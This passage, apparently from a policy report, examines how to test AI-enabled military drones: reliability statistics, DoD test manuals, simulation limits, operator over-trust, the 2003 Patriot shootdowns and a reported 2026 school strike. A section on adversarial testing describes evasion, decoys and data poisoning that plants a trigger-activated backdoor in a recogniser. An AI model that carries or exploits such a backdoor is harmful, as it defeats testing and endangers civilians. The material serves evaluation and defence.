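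Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route. If an observer has no prior opinion about a program, and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is only one in two. To give the same odds for a billion hours, the observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure. A development method's good record doesn't make up for the missing test hours, because ten successful systems out of ten justify only about 92 per cent confidence in the eleventh.

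They also showed that returns diminish well below these extremes. Testers of a command and control system needed a total running time of 22 times the average time between failures to reach one level of reliability. Making the system nearly four times as reliable brought the total to 70 times the average. The large faults had shown up first, and the remaining ones were rare and slow to find.

The argument has held up, although it does not set one limit for every system. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected that readers had credited them with hard cut-offs such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*,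 it also includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

An army can learn much of what it needs to know about the example drone from a practical number of test flights. A few hundred could show whether its mission reliability is closer to 90 or 99 per cent. Showing that wrongful attacks are rare enough takes many more. If the army flies 50,000 missions a year and will tolerate five wrongful attacks a year, it has to show a rate of no more than one in 10,000 missions, which takes about 30,000 test flights with no wrongful attacks.

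### Getting more from each test

Simulation can provide more trials. By 2020 the driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that fast computers had made very long tests feasible, but they thought the doubt would then shift to the simulator and the software that marks each result as right or wrong. For example, if a simulator models snow badly, a million simulated winter flights will mostly measure how the drone performs in unrealistic conditions.

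Testers can also choose test conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. In a designed experiment, they vary range, light, terrain and season according to a plan, so that each flight provides information about several factors at once. This is a good way to find the conditions in which a system performs poorly.

To get an overall reliability figure from a designed experiment, testers have to weight the result for each condition by how often they expect that condition in use. Suppose the drone finds 95 per cent of vehicles on bare ground and 60 per cent on snow. If a fifth of its flights are over snow, the overall figure is 88 per cent. With the same test data, the figure is about 64 per cent for a winter campaign in which nine flights in ten are over snow.

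Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, raise further objections to tests built from chosen scenarios. Nobody has a convincing rule for when to stop, and a team can cover every scenario on its list without knowing how much risk remains. It may also spend time on faults that would almost never appear in use. Random testing tends to find common faults first, but it can take a very long time to reach rare and dangerous situations. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

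A third reply is to use evidence gathered before the test. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor gives each possible failure rate a starting probability, known as a prior, and updates it with the test results. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience can make the result more optimistic than the evidence justifies. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this risk by having the assessor state only what the earlier evidence supports, then calculate the result under the least favourable prior that fits that statement.

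Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the failure probability is no higher than a design goal ε. Let p be the highest failure probability the army will accept. After n flights without a failure, the lowest confidence that the drone meets p is:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the design goal is one failure in 1,000 flights and the army will accept one in 100. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the system meets the design goal needs 83 flights without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the army's limit. An assessor who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 569. The zero-failure formula requires 299. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020 for the claim that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Supporting that claim took 69 million miles without a death when prior evidence was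 strong, 476 million when it was weak, and 275 million by the classical method.

The method requires much more testing when failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, supporting a claim to be 20 per cent safer than human drivers took 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion by the classical method. Small doubts about a new version also add many miles. After 69 million failure-free miles with the old software, engineers needed another 19 million if they were 99 per cent sure that the new software was no worse, and another 170 million if they were 80 per cent sure.

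Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the least favourable prior, and so what counts as "conservative", depends on the claim. A prior that is cautious for a claim about the failure rate may be optimistic for a claim about surviving the next hundred flights.

The method's weakest point is the starting confidence. An assessor might justify 90 per cent for the timer that disarms the drone after 40 minutes, because it is ordinary hand-written software. The same figure would be hard to justify for a recogniser that has had no exposure to snow. The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests complementing physical tests with mathematical proof, which could supply some of the missing confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and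 its surroundings. Nobody has a complete formal description of what an armoured vehicle can look like.

The last reply is to restrict the drone's use so that a modest reliability figure is enough. Suppose the army uses it only over a stretch of desert where one object in five is an armoured vehicle. A recogniser with 99 per cent recall and 99 per cent specificity is then right in 96 per cent of its alarms, compared with 9 per cent over the farmland. The army could begin there and widen the area as evidence grows, a policy that researchers have also proposed for driverless cars. But flights over empty desert provide little evidence about villages, so each extension needs its own tests. The enemy may also move its armour out of the permitted area.

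### How reliable is enough?

One answer is a fixed threshold, such as the airliner standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fixed threshold is clear, and an army can write it into a contract. It can also have a sensible basis. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, at the airliner rate, a given system would have about a one-in-ten chance of causing any such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The strongest objection is that the same failure rate does much more harm in some places than in others. One wrongful attack in 1,000 flights might be tolerable over an empty desert but not over a town.

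A second answer is that the drone should be no worse than trained humans doing the same job. This avoids holding machines to a standard that soldiers don't meet, and it has some appeal where people make many mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. But an average error rate doesn't show whether many errors happen at once. Soldiers make different mistakes on different days, whereas a thousand drones with the same recogniser can all make the same mistake on the first snowy morning. The comparison also needs data on human errors. Zhao and colleagues took a benchmark of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers from American road statistics, but wrongful attacks in war are much harder to count.

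The third answer is to set a stricter threshold where a failure could do more harm. Car makers do something similar under the safety standard ISO 26262, which requires more rigorous work where a hazard is more severe, more frequent or harder for the driver to control. Directive 3000.09 takes the same approach to testing. But the worst failures must then be the rarest, and rare failures are the hardest to rule out by testing. In Britain's nuclear industry, reliability requirements grew stricter faster than engineers' ability to check them improved. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, and Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that the figure for a proposed new reactor was one in a billion.

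Scaling the required reliability to the potential harm is still the most defensible of the three approaches, provided that officials admit when tests cannot support the required figure. They can then restrict the weapon's use enough that a figure tests can support is sufficient, or refuse to field it.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities for autonomous weapons, including "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It is unclear whether the department has published any such thresholds. Because the directive lists them under research and not in the fielding checklist, it does not require the three officials who approve the drone for use to compare its test results with any minimum figure.

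## Testing under realistic conditions and against an enemy

A minimum figure would mean little if the drone was tested on a sunny range against tanks parked in the open. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, in effect since 9 December 2024, sets out how operational testers should make AI tests resemble real use. Testers use the manual to judge whether a system accomplishes its mission, whether ordinary units can operate and maintain it, whether it survives attack and, if it is a weapon, whether it destroys its targets.

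The manual was apparently still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, included it with no amendments. DOT&E, which wrote it, has since promised to overhaul the test manuals, so the details may change. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, the method used to train the drone's recogniser.

### Four sets of data

The Department of Defense manual divides the data for a learned model into four sets.

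| Data set | Purpose | Source | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Real data, synthetic data or both | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning, and tuning its settings | Same population as the training data | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Possibly the same population again | Yes, and so do the testers |
| Independent test | Judging performance in operational conditions | Planning scenarios and expected conditions of use, with some examples unlike the training data | No |

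Developers who had the independent data could spoil them without meaning to. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the drone's recogniser, each of which really finds 90 per cent of armoured vehicles. It tests all 20 on images of the same 400 vehicles and submits the version with the highest score. If the versions make unrelated errors, that score will typically be about 93 per cent, through luck. The images no longer give a fair measure of the chosen version because the company used them to choose it. On images that played no part in the choice, it would score about 90 per cent.

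This protection weakens as the independent test set is reused. If testers report that the recogniser missed three tanks under camouflage nets, the developer will sensibly add images of tanks under nets to the training data. The next score on the same test images will partly reflect how well the developer responded to that report. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time, which helps limit this problem.

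Keeping test data secret doesn't make it different from the training data, though. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a common practice in which developers set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for tests, and outside testers get part of that share as their independent set. A tester who relied on this for the drone would have many secret images of summer landscapes and none of snow. Under the manual, the independent data should instead come from existing scenarios, such as the Pentagon's plans for possible wars, and should allow for faulty or spurious inputs. If one of those scenarios is a winter campaign, the testers have a reason to collect images of snow even though the specification never mentions it.

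### From the model to the mission

Testers can run the recogniser by itself on thousands of stored images without flying a drone. At this stage they may look for bias, unstable results and weaknesses under attack, while the developer retrains the model until it reaches the required figures. The Department of Defense manual describes what tests of the model alone "may include" and what tests of the model inside the system "must include". It is right to put more emphasis on testing the whole system, because the recogniser will be fielded only as part of a drone.

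The developer may have to compress the recogniser to fit the drone's small processor, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits. The compressed version is a different model from the one that scored 94 per cent on a powerful workstation, and it might miss faint, distant vehicles first. The manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression and to evaluate how the model interacts with the other components and what happens if it makes a mistake. A drone may contain several models, so even if the recogniser works perfectly, the drone could attack the wrong field because the navigation model took it there.

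Most finished models give the same output whenever they get the same input, as the National Academies committee points out, but sensor data in the field contains noise, gaps and errors. Learned models often fail abruptly under such conditions, in ways that are hard to understand. A smear on the camera lens that a soldier would barely notice could conceivably matter more than an extra kilometre of range.

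The last step is a set of operational cases, in which the complete system carries out missions. Soldiers from an ordinary unit plan a search, launch the drone and deal with whatever goes wrong, while other soldiers play the enemy. Testers collect data on whether the drone perceived the scene, processed it properly and acted on it, so they can tell whether a failure came from a dirty lens, for example, or a bad model. They also measure how well the operators understand and control the drone. They record anything unexpected, and they have to build an argument about the drone's performance across the whole range of conditions, including those they did not fly in.

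All three steps depend on access to the model. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), including a DOT&E official, write that many test methods from AI research are inadequate for Pentagon programmes because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. To address this, the manual makes programme managers responsible for getting testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. When the government cannot query the model separately, the Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to design tests of the whole system that provoke the failures typical of learned models, such as sharp reactions to tiny changes. Testing the drone this way requires many more flights.

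### Looking for conditions missing from the training data

Distribution shift caused the drone's failure in its first winter. It is hard to test for because the dangerous conditions may be ones nobody thought of. The Department of Defense manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and how closely the test data match the real environment, including in which features occur together.

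Testers need images that differ from the training data in the same ways that wartime conditions will. A test set that closely resembles the training data can't show how the system performs when conditions change. Random static would differ greatly from the training data, but testing on it wouldn't show how well the system recognizes tanks.

Principal components analysis finds the directions in which a set of data varies most, so testers can use it to compare two collections. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends it for checking synthetic data against real data. If the two collections vary in very different ways, the synthetic images probably have a flaw. The same comparison between summer training images and winter test images should pick up snow easily, because snow brightens the whole scene. It might miss a tractor whose load looks like a turret, because that image would be statistically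 ordinary even though it would fool the recogniser.

Another approach is to cover combinations of conditions. Suppose the testers choose three landscapes, three kinds of ground, three levels of light and three ranges. There are 81 possible combinations, but nine flights are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once:

| Flight | Landscape | Ground | Light | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
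| 1 | Desert | Dry | Noon | 500 m |
| 2 | Desert | Wet | Dusk | 1 km |
| 3 | Desert | Snow | Night | 2 km |
| 4 | Farmland | Dry | Dusk | 2 km |
| 5 | Farmland | Wet | Night | 500 m |
| 6 | Farmland | Snow | Noon | 1 km |
| 7 | Woodland | Dry | Night | 1 km |
| 8 | Woodland | Wet | Noon | 2 km |
| 9 | Woodland | Snow | Dusk | 500 m |

The test plan pairs snow with every landscape, light level and range, but it leaves out snowy farmland at dusk, so it could miss a fault that needs all three conditions. Covering every combination of three conditions takes 27 flights. One flight per combination can expose a gross fault but can't establish a failure rate.

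Even testing a full set of combinations of conditions leaves gaps between test points, and no theory predicts how a learned model will behave in those gaps. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that the conditions where a model performs poorly may be scattered throughout the range instead of lying at the edges. Standard experimental designs therefore tend to make such models look more predictable than they are.

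The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A planned set of flights may be enough to measure the average. To look for the worst case, testers can use a search program that chooses each test based on earlier results. If the recogniser's score drops slightly when the sun is low, the program tries a lower sun, then adds long shadows, and so on until the recogniser fails. The search tools are designed for testers who already have a reliable simulator.

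### What simulation can and cannot show

The Department of Defense manual calls for a mix of live, virtual and constructive trials. In a live trial, real people use real equipment. In a virtual trial, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive trial the people are simulated too. Testers can combine them, for instance by flying one real drone while software adds 30 simulated ones to the operator's map.

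Simulation is the only practical way to run some tests, such as checking whether an armed drone would attack a bus in a crowded village. A simulator can also run thousands of combinations of conditions to find the few worth testing in live flight. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended exploring the behaviour of autonomous systems in simulation, then checking in the real world that the difficult cases come out the same way.

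It is hard to check that a simulation is realistic enough. The most faithful simulation runs the drone's actual software in real time, with realistic inputs from every sensor. Anything less may miss important failures, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, and even small timing errors can matter. Learned models can also respond to features that a person would not notice. If simulated snow has a slightly too regular texture, the recogniser might treat that texture as a reliable sign of background and perform better in the simulator than outdoors.

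Testers most want a simulator for conditions where they have no live data, but according to the guidebook, no method can validate a simulation there if the system's behaviour may change sharply. For example, if a simulator agrees with 50 real flights over dry farmland, testers have some reason to trust its results for dry farmland, but its results for snow are better used to help choose the next test flights.

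Simulators can also leave out people's reactions. A dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, easily beat a human pilot in simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. It stopped performing as it had in the simulator when DARPA put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that test pilots shut the program down because of many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the researchers. The case is a good reason to put users into trials early, because a tactic has no military value if the pilot always cancels it, but it is not direct evidence about image recognition.

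Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) recommends that the department give contractors and testers a common set of validated simulation tools. Separate programmes now risk building overlapping ones. Shared models of terrain and enemy equipment would save money and make results easier to compare. But a mistake in how those models simulate snow, for example, would affect every programme that used them, so the case for common tools depends on someone continuing to check them against real flights.

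### Attacks on the recogniser

Snow falls on both armies, but an enemy looks for whatever the drone handles worst. Adversarial testing means trying to make the system fail in the ways an opponent would. The Department of Defense manual requires it as part of tests of whether a system survives attack. Four threats are especially relevant to the example drone:

- Evasion changes how a real target looks so that the recogniser misses it or labels it as something else. Testers want to know how much disguise it takes, and whether the drone gives any warning.
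- Decoys make harmless objects look like targets. The tests should show how many weapons the drone wastes on them, and whether it ever mistakes a civilian object for one.
- Jamming cuts the radio link or corrupts the drone's position. The question for testers is whether the drone stays inside its marked area and disarms itself on time.
- Poisoning corrupts the data from which the model learns. Testers need to trace where the images came from, because the damage happens long before the drone reaches the range.

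Poisoning is the hardest of these to detect. An attacker may train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, such as a symbol painted on a vehicle. A recogniser with such a backdoor could pass every flight in the operational test. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warns that the best available tests may not find a backdoor before someone uses it.

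Published research is a doubtful guide to how serious these threats are, because attacks that work well in the laboratory may not work on the battlefield. The National Academies committee found that studies of attacks generally assumed unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary military security should prevent, and measured results on standard research data sets that simulate operational attacks poorly. The assumption of access is more realistic for drones, since an enemy may recover one with the model still on board, and decoys don't require access to the model at all.

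The same committee also found that a model's ordinary performance often fell as its resistance to attack improved, and that defences designed for known attacks did not work against new ones. Developers can train the recogniser to limit its worst errors, but this lowers its average score. The drone might then find 90 per cent of undisguised vehicles instead of 94, but miss fewer when the enemy starts using disguises. An army that rewards the contractor only for finding undisguised vehicles should expect to get the model that copes less well with disguises.

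CNAS suggests changing the Pentagon's test safety rules to account for the fact that losing an uncrewed aircraft doesn't kill a pilot. Testers could then push a drone closer to failure than they would a crewed fighter. People on the ground would still need protection, especially from an armed drone whose recognition system is under attack.

### What the official guidance still lacks

In 2023 the main problem was a lack of official guidance. The National Academies committee reported that year that the US air force tested AI with ad hoc, project-specific methods. DOT&E had not published formal department-wide guidance on AI, and the air force had worked mainly on individual vision and language models and less on the systems around them. The committee also recommended a permanent effort to attack AI systems and use the results in tests.

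The 2024 manual filled the gap in formal guidance, and in 2025 the department added two guidebooks for developmental testers. The February guidebook gives them a sequence of questions about the data, the model, the complete system and its performance after fielding. It also describes faults to look for in the data, such as "giraffing", in which a model detects giraffes that are not there because its training set contained too many of them. A recogniser trained mostly on pictures of tanks could similarly mistake tractors for tanks.

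The second, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), came out in September and covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, including those that run on complex hand-written rules, which the February guidebook largely leaves out. Its methods include trials on surrogate vehicles, automated searches for unusual results and deliberate tests of failure paths. It also acknowledges that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. A requirement that a drone "behave appropriately near civilians", for example, is hard to test until someone defines measurable criteria for it.

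CNAS found a similar problem with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Its 2025 study recommends turning words such as "equitability" into measures testers can assess, which testers and operators would revise as missions change. It also warns of "hidden AI", meaning learned components that users or testers don't know are in a system. If a supplier quietly replaced the drone's hand-written landing software with a learned model, the army might never think to test it for distribution shift. CNAS wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose such components.

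Official approval of training data is another weak point. Department policy requires someone to approve data and models for their intended use, but the February 2025 guidebook noted that no official guidance explained how to do this for data. There were no published procedures for machine-learning models either. The army could therefore have a detailed plan for testing its drone but no agreed standard for judging whether the images used to train it were good enough.

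### When the enemy changes tactics

Suppose that in the drone's operational test, the soldiers playing the enemy hide tanks under nets, put out inflatable decoys and jam the radio, as the real enemy is doing, and the drone finds 90 per cent of the tanks. A week after the test ends, the real enemy starts welding sheet-metal sheds over its tanks, and the drone now finds 35 per cent of them.

It is fair to call the test realistic, because the testers had copied the enemy accurately. Requiring a realistic test to predict the enemy's next tactic would rule out every test against a thinking opponent. But a weapon that the army hopes to use for years needs a stricter standard than an accurate copy of last week's enemy.

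A more useful test would let the opposing team change its methods partway through. Testers could record how far the drone's performance fell, how long the operators took to notice and how long the developer needed to correct it. For example, one drone might find 95 per cent of tanks against familiar tactics and another 88 per cent. After the change, the first might find 40 per cent and its operators might take three weeks to notice, while the second might find 75 per cent and its operators might notice in two days. An army that expects a long war should probably buy the second drone, even though a test with fixed tactics would favour the first.

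Tests against an opposing team are harder to standardise. A clever team will make the same drone look worse than a less capable team would, so officials couldn't easily compare the results of two programmes or hold them to one threshold. They could reduce the problem by using the same team for competing designs and by publishing, at least within the department, which tactics it tried.

Existing policy already covers much of this. Directive 3000.09 requires a demonstration of fast reprogramming, and the Department of Defense manual requires testers to support timely detection of drift, meaning changes in the incoming data after fielding. Drift detection compares current camera images with the training images, so it should catch a snowfall that alters every image. But it may miss a good decoy, which looks just like the tanks in the training set.

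Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI to be updated within hours or days during a war. He said at the launch of the CNAS study that units could not always send updates back to a central test facility "in the heat of war", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and suggested training qualified AI testers to work inside combat units. That could shorten the delay after the sheds appear. The testers would still need images that the developer had not used, with reliable labels, and after a week the brigade might have hundreds of pictures of sheds but no way to tell which ones had tanks inside.

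## The operator as part of the tested system

If operators can't tell which sheds have tanks inside, asking them to approve each attack adds little protection. How well operators can check the machine depends on what the screen shows, how much time they have, and how far they trust the machine. Testing the recogniser alone measures none of this, so officials need evidence from trials of the operator and the machine together.

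Operators can trust a system too much or too little. Over-trust, or automation bias, is a tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubts. It includes missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. Under-trust means rejecting correct output, often after a run of false alarms.

### How much a human check adds

One version of the example drone attacks only the vehicle an operator taps on a screen. Suppose its recogniser proposes 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 are armoured and 100 are tractors.

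| Operator | Armoured vehicles attacked | Tractors attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Accepts 98% of proposals, right or wrong | 882 | 98 | 10% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Rejects 95% of wrong proposals and 60% of right ones | 360 | 5 | 1.4% |

The operator who accepts nearly everything saves two tractors and lets 18 tanks escape. The share of wrong attacks doesn't change, because this operator's few rejections are unrelated to what is in the picture. The operator in the last row saves almost every tractor, but the army loses most of the drone's value.

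To detect over-trust, testers need to know what share of wrong proposals the operator rejects. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove over-trust, because a careful operator would also accept nearly everything from a recogniser that was right 999 times in 1,000. A good recogniser makes few errors, so testers will have to plant wrong proposals to measure how many the operator rejects.

### The Patriot shootdowns

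On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

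The Patriot crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. The inquiry found that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and a poor picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

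Ten days later a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot.

The Defense Science Board's 2005 report on Patriot found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suits defence against a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If one sortie in 1,000 had set off a false missile alarm, there would have been about 41 false alarms, more than four for every missile engaged.

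The board reported that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The larger problem was how crews handled false alarms. The British inquiry found that the crew was fully trained, but on generic threats, with too little attention to Iraq's actual weapons or to recognising false alarms. A useful team test would have sent friendly jets with transponders that weren't working towards a crew with one minute to decide.

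### Experiments on over-trust

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with more than 500 people in a simulated drone war. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemy or civilian, then saw one again without its mark and had to say whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The participants were students and online volunteers doing a very hard memory task, so trained soldiers with the image still in front of them might well do better.

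Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. These participants were also members of the public, but the result is still a reason to worry about short familiarisation courses, which could conceivably leave operators with just enough knowledge to over-trust the drone.

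Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. The same may happen to operators checking a recogniser that is nearly always right. If so, a test that plants a wrong proposal in every second picture would make operators look far more alert than they will be in the field.

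### What testers must measure

The Department of Defense manual on operational tests of AI requires a strategy for evaluating how people and the machine work together. It lists what testers must evaluate but lets them design the trials. For the example drone, they might proceed as follows.

| What testers must evaluate | A possible trial |
|---|---|
| Whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected limits | Pause the flight and ask which vehicle the drone will propose next, first over grass and then over snow |
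| Whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react so as to prevent harm | Make the recogniser label a tractor as armour, and time the operator |
| Whether there is confidence between user and system | Compare how often operators accept right and wrong proposals |
| How often the system does its tasks, how often it does unintended ones, and how quickly it responds to users | Measure the delay between the command to abort and the drone's turn |
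| Usability, instructions and support | Give ordinary soldiers the issued handbook, with no company engineer in the room |

Testers have to combine these results. Suppose the drone dives from 600 metres away at 40 metres a second, so it reaches the target in 15 seconds. The operator needs nine seconds to notice that the target is a tractor and four to give the abort command, and the drone needs three to turn away. Each time might look acceptable on its own, but they add up to 16 seconds, so the drone hits the tractor before it can turn away.

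Two of the measures, confidence and workload, need careful interpretation. Confidence is a poor goal in itself, because the Patriot crews had plenty of it. The manual defines workload as how much work the system can handle, so measuring it would not reveal that an operator was exhausted. The cognitive and physiological assessments of operators that the manual calls for elsewhere are more likely to reveal this.

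If operators reject all 29 planted errors in a test, the zero-failure formula gives 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 90 per cent of such errors. But if one unusually good sergeant took all 29 trials, the result can't be applied to the rest of the brigade.

Directive 3000.09 also requires the military services to establish training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. It sets no minimum hours or pass mark. The best course would probably include practice on cases the weapon gets wrong, since operators who have only seen it succeed have no reason to doubt it. Like the rest of the directive, this requirement usually doesn't cover people who use decision-support software, even when that software helps choose targets.

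### Targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The system grew out of the project that began in 2017. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

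A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work, each would have had nearly half an hour per target, so the pace doesn't show that they checked the list badly unless the number of people checking it is also known.

On the first day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reported. More than 120 days later, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S.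 strike that killed* (2026). They were still unpublished in late October.

The best-supported explanation for the strike on the school is outdated intelligence, which KEYT's sources said had marked the site as a naval base. The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Just Security. Early accounts differed. One person told reporters that the military had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators also found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen and the relevant computer systems were not connected, The Decoder reported. Intelligence officers are supposed to check older records against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

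AI's part in the strike is less certain. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the site was among Maven's recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which relayed this, adds that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who was not part of the inquiry, believes a person made the final decision.

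Claude's role is disputed too. Kane and Chaudhry write that Claude generated targets, while Oman Observer reports that it works alongside Maven and does not create targets directly. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets. No public evidence shows that Claude proposed the school.

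In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. According to Military Times's summary of their explanation, the data that people had curated and fed to Maven was stale. Military Times also cited 2024 figures that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent and human analysts' at 84 per cent. Those figures have limited relevance to Minab, because the reported error there was in a record, not in recognising an object in a picture.

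Blaming either the human or the AI is unhelpful, at least for a tester. If the records did label the school as a military site, Maven could have worked as designed when it recommended the school as a target, and a test that scored its recommendations against the same records would have counted this one as correct. A planner without Maven might also have picked the site, but EconoTimes reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and a person might have used some of that time to look at a recent photograph. A test of the staff and Maven together could check this by planting out-of-date records in the database and counting how many the staff catch at wartime speed.

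Fewer people were also available to catch them. In 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Central Command's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). Bloomberg's sources said such specialists had not assessed the school site. Staff cuts like these change the system that is choosing targets, even if the software stays the same, so they should prompt a new test, as a new model would.

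Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). An AI checker could help if it compares each record with fresh imagery, but it will repeat the old records' mistakes if it relies only on them.

### Can a human check lower the standard for the machine?

Officials often assume that a machine needs to be less reliable when a person approves each action, and the arithmetic can support this. Without an operator, the army needs the 2,995 clean passes calculated earlier to show that the drone stays within a limit of one wrongful attack per 1,000 civilian vehicles. If operators catch nine wrong proposals in ten, the drone can meet the same limit even if its recogniser wrongly proposes one civilian vehicle in 100, and showing that rate takes only 299 clean passes. Testing the operators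 with 29 planted errors brings the total to 328 trials, although confidence in the combined result may be as low as 90 per cent because either test could mislead.

An operator is also useful in practice because people can catch some errors that the developer and testers failed to foresee. A soldier knows what snow is and has seen tractors in it, whether or not the training data included either.

But the calculation depends on how often operators reject wrong proposals. If they reject only 2 per cent, the drone attacks about one civilian vehicle in 102. The recogniser and the operator may also make errors in the same conditions. Over snow, the recogniser might propose one tractor in ten, and an operator looking at the same small, blurred picture might reject only 30 per cent of those proposals. The drone would then attack seven tractors in 100, 70 times the limit, even if the recogniser and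 the operator had both passed their tests over summer farmland.

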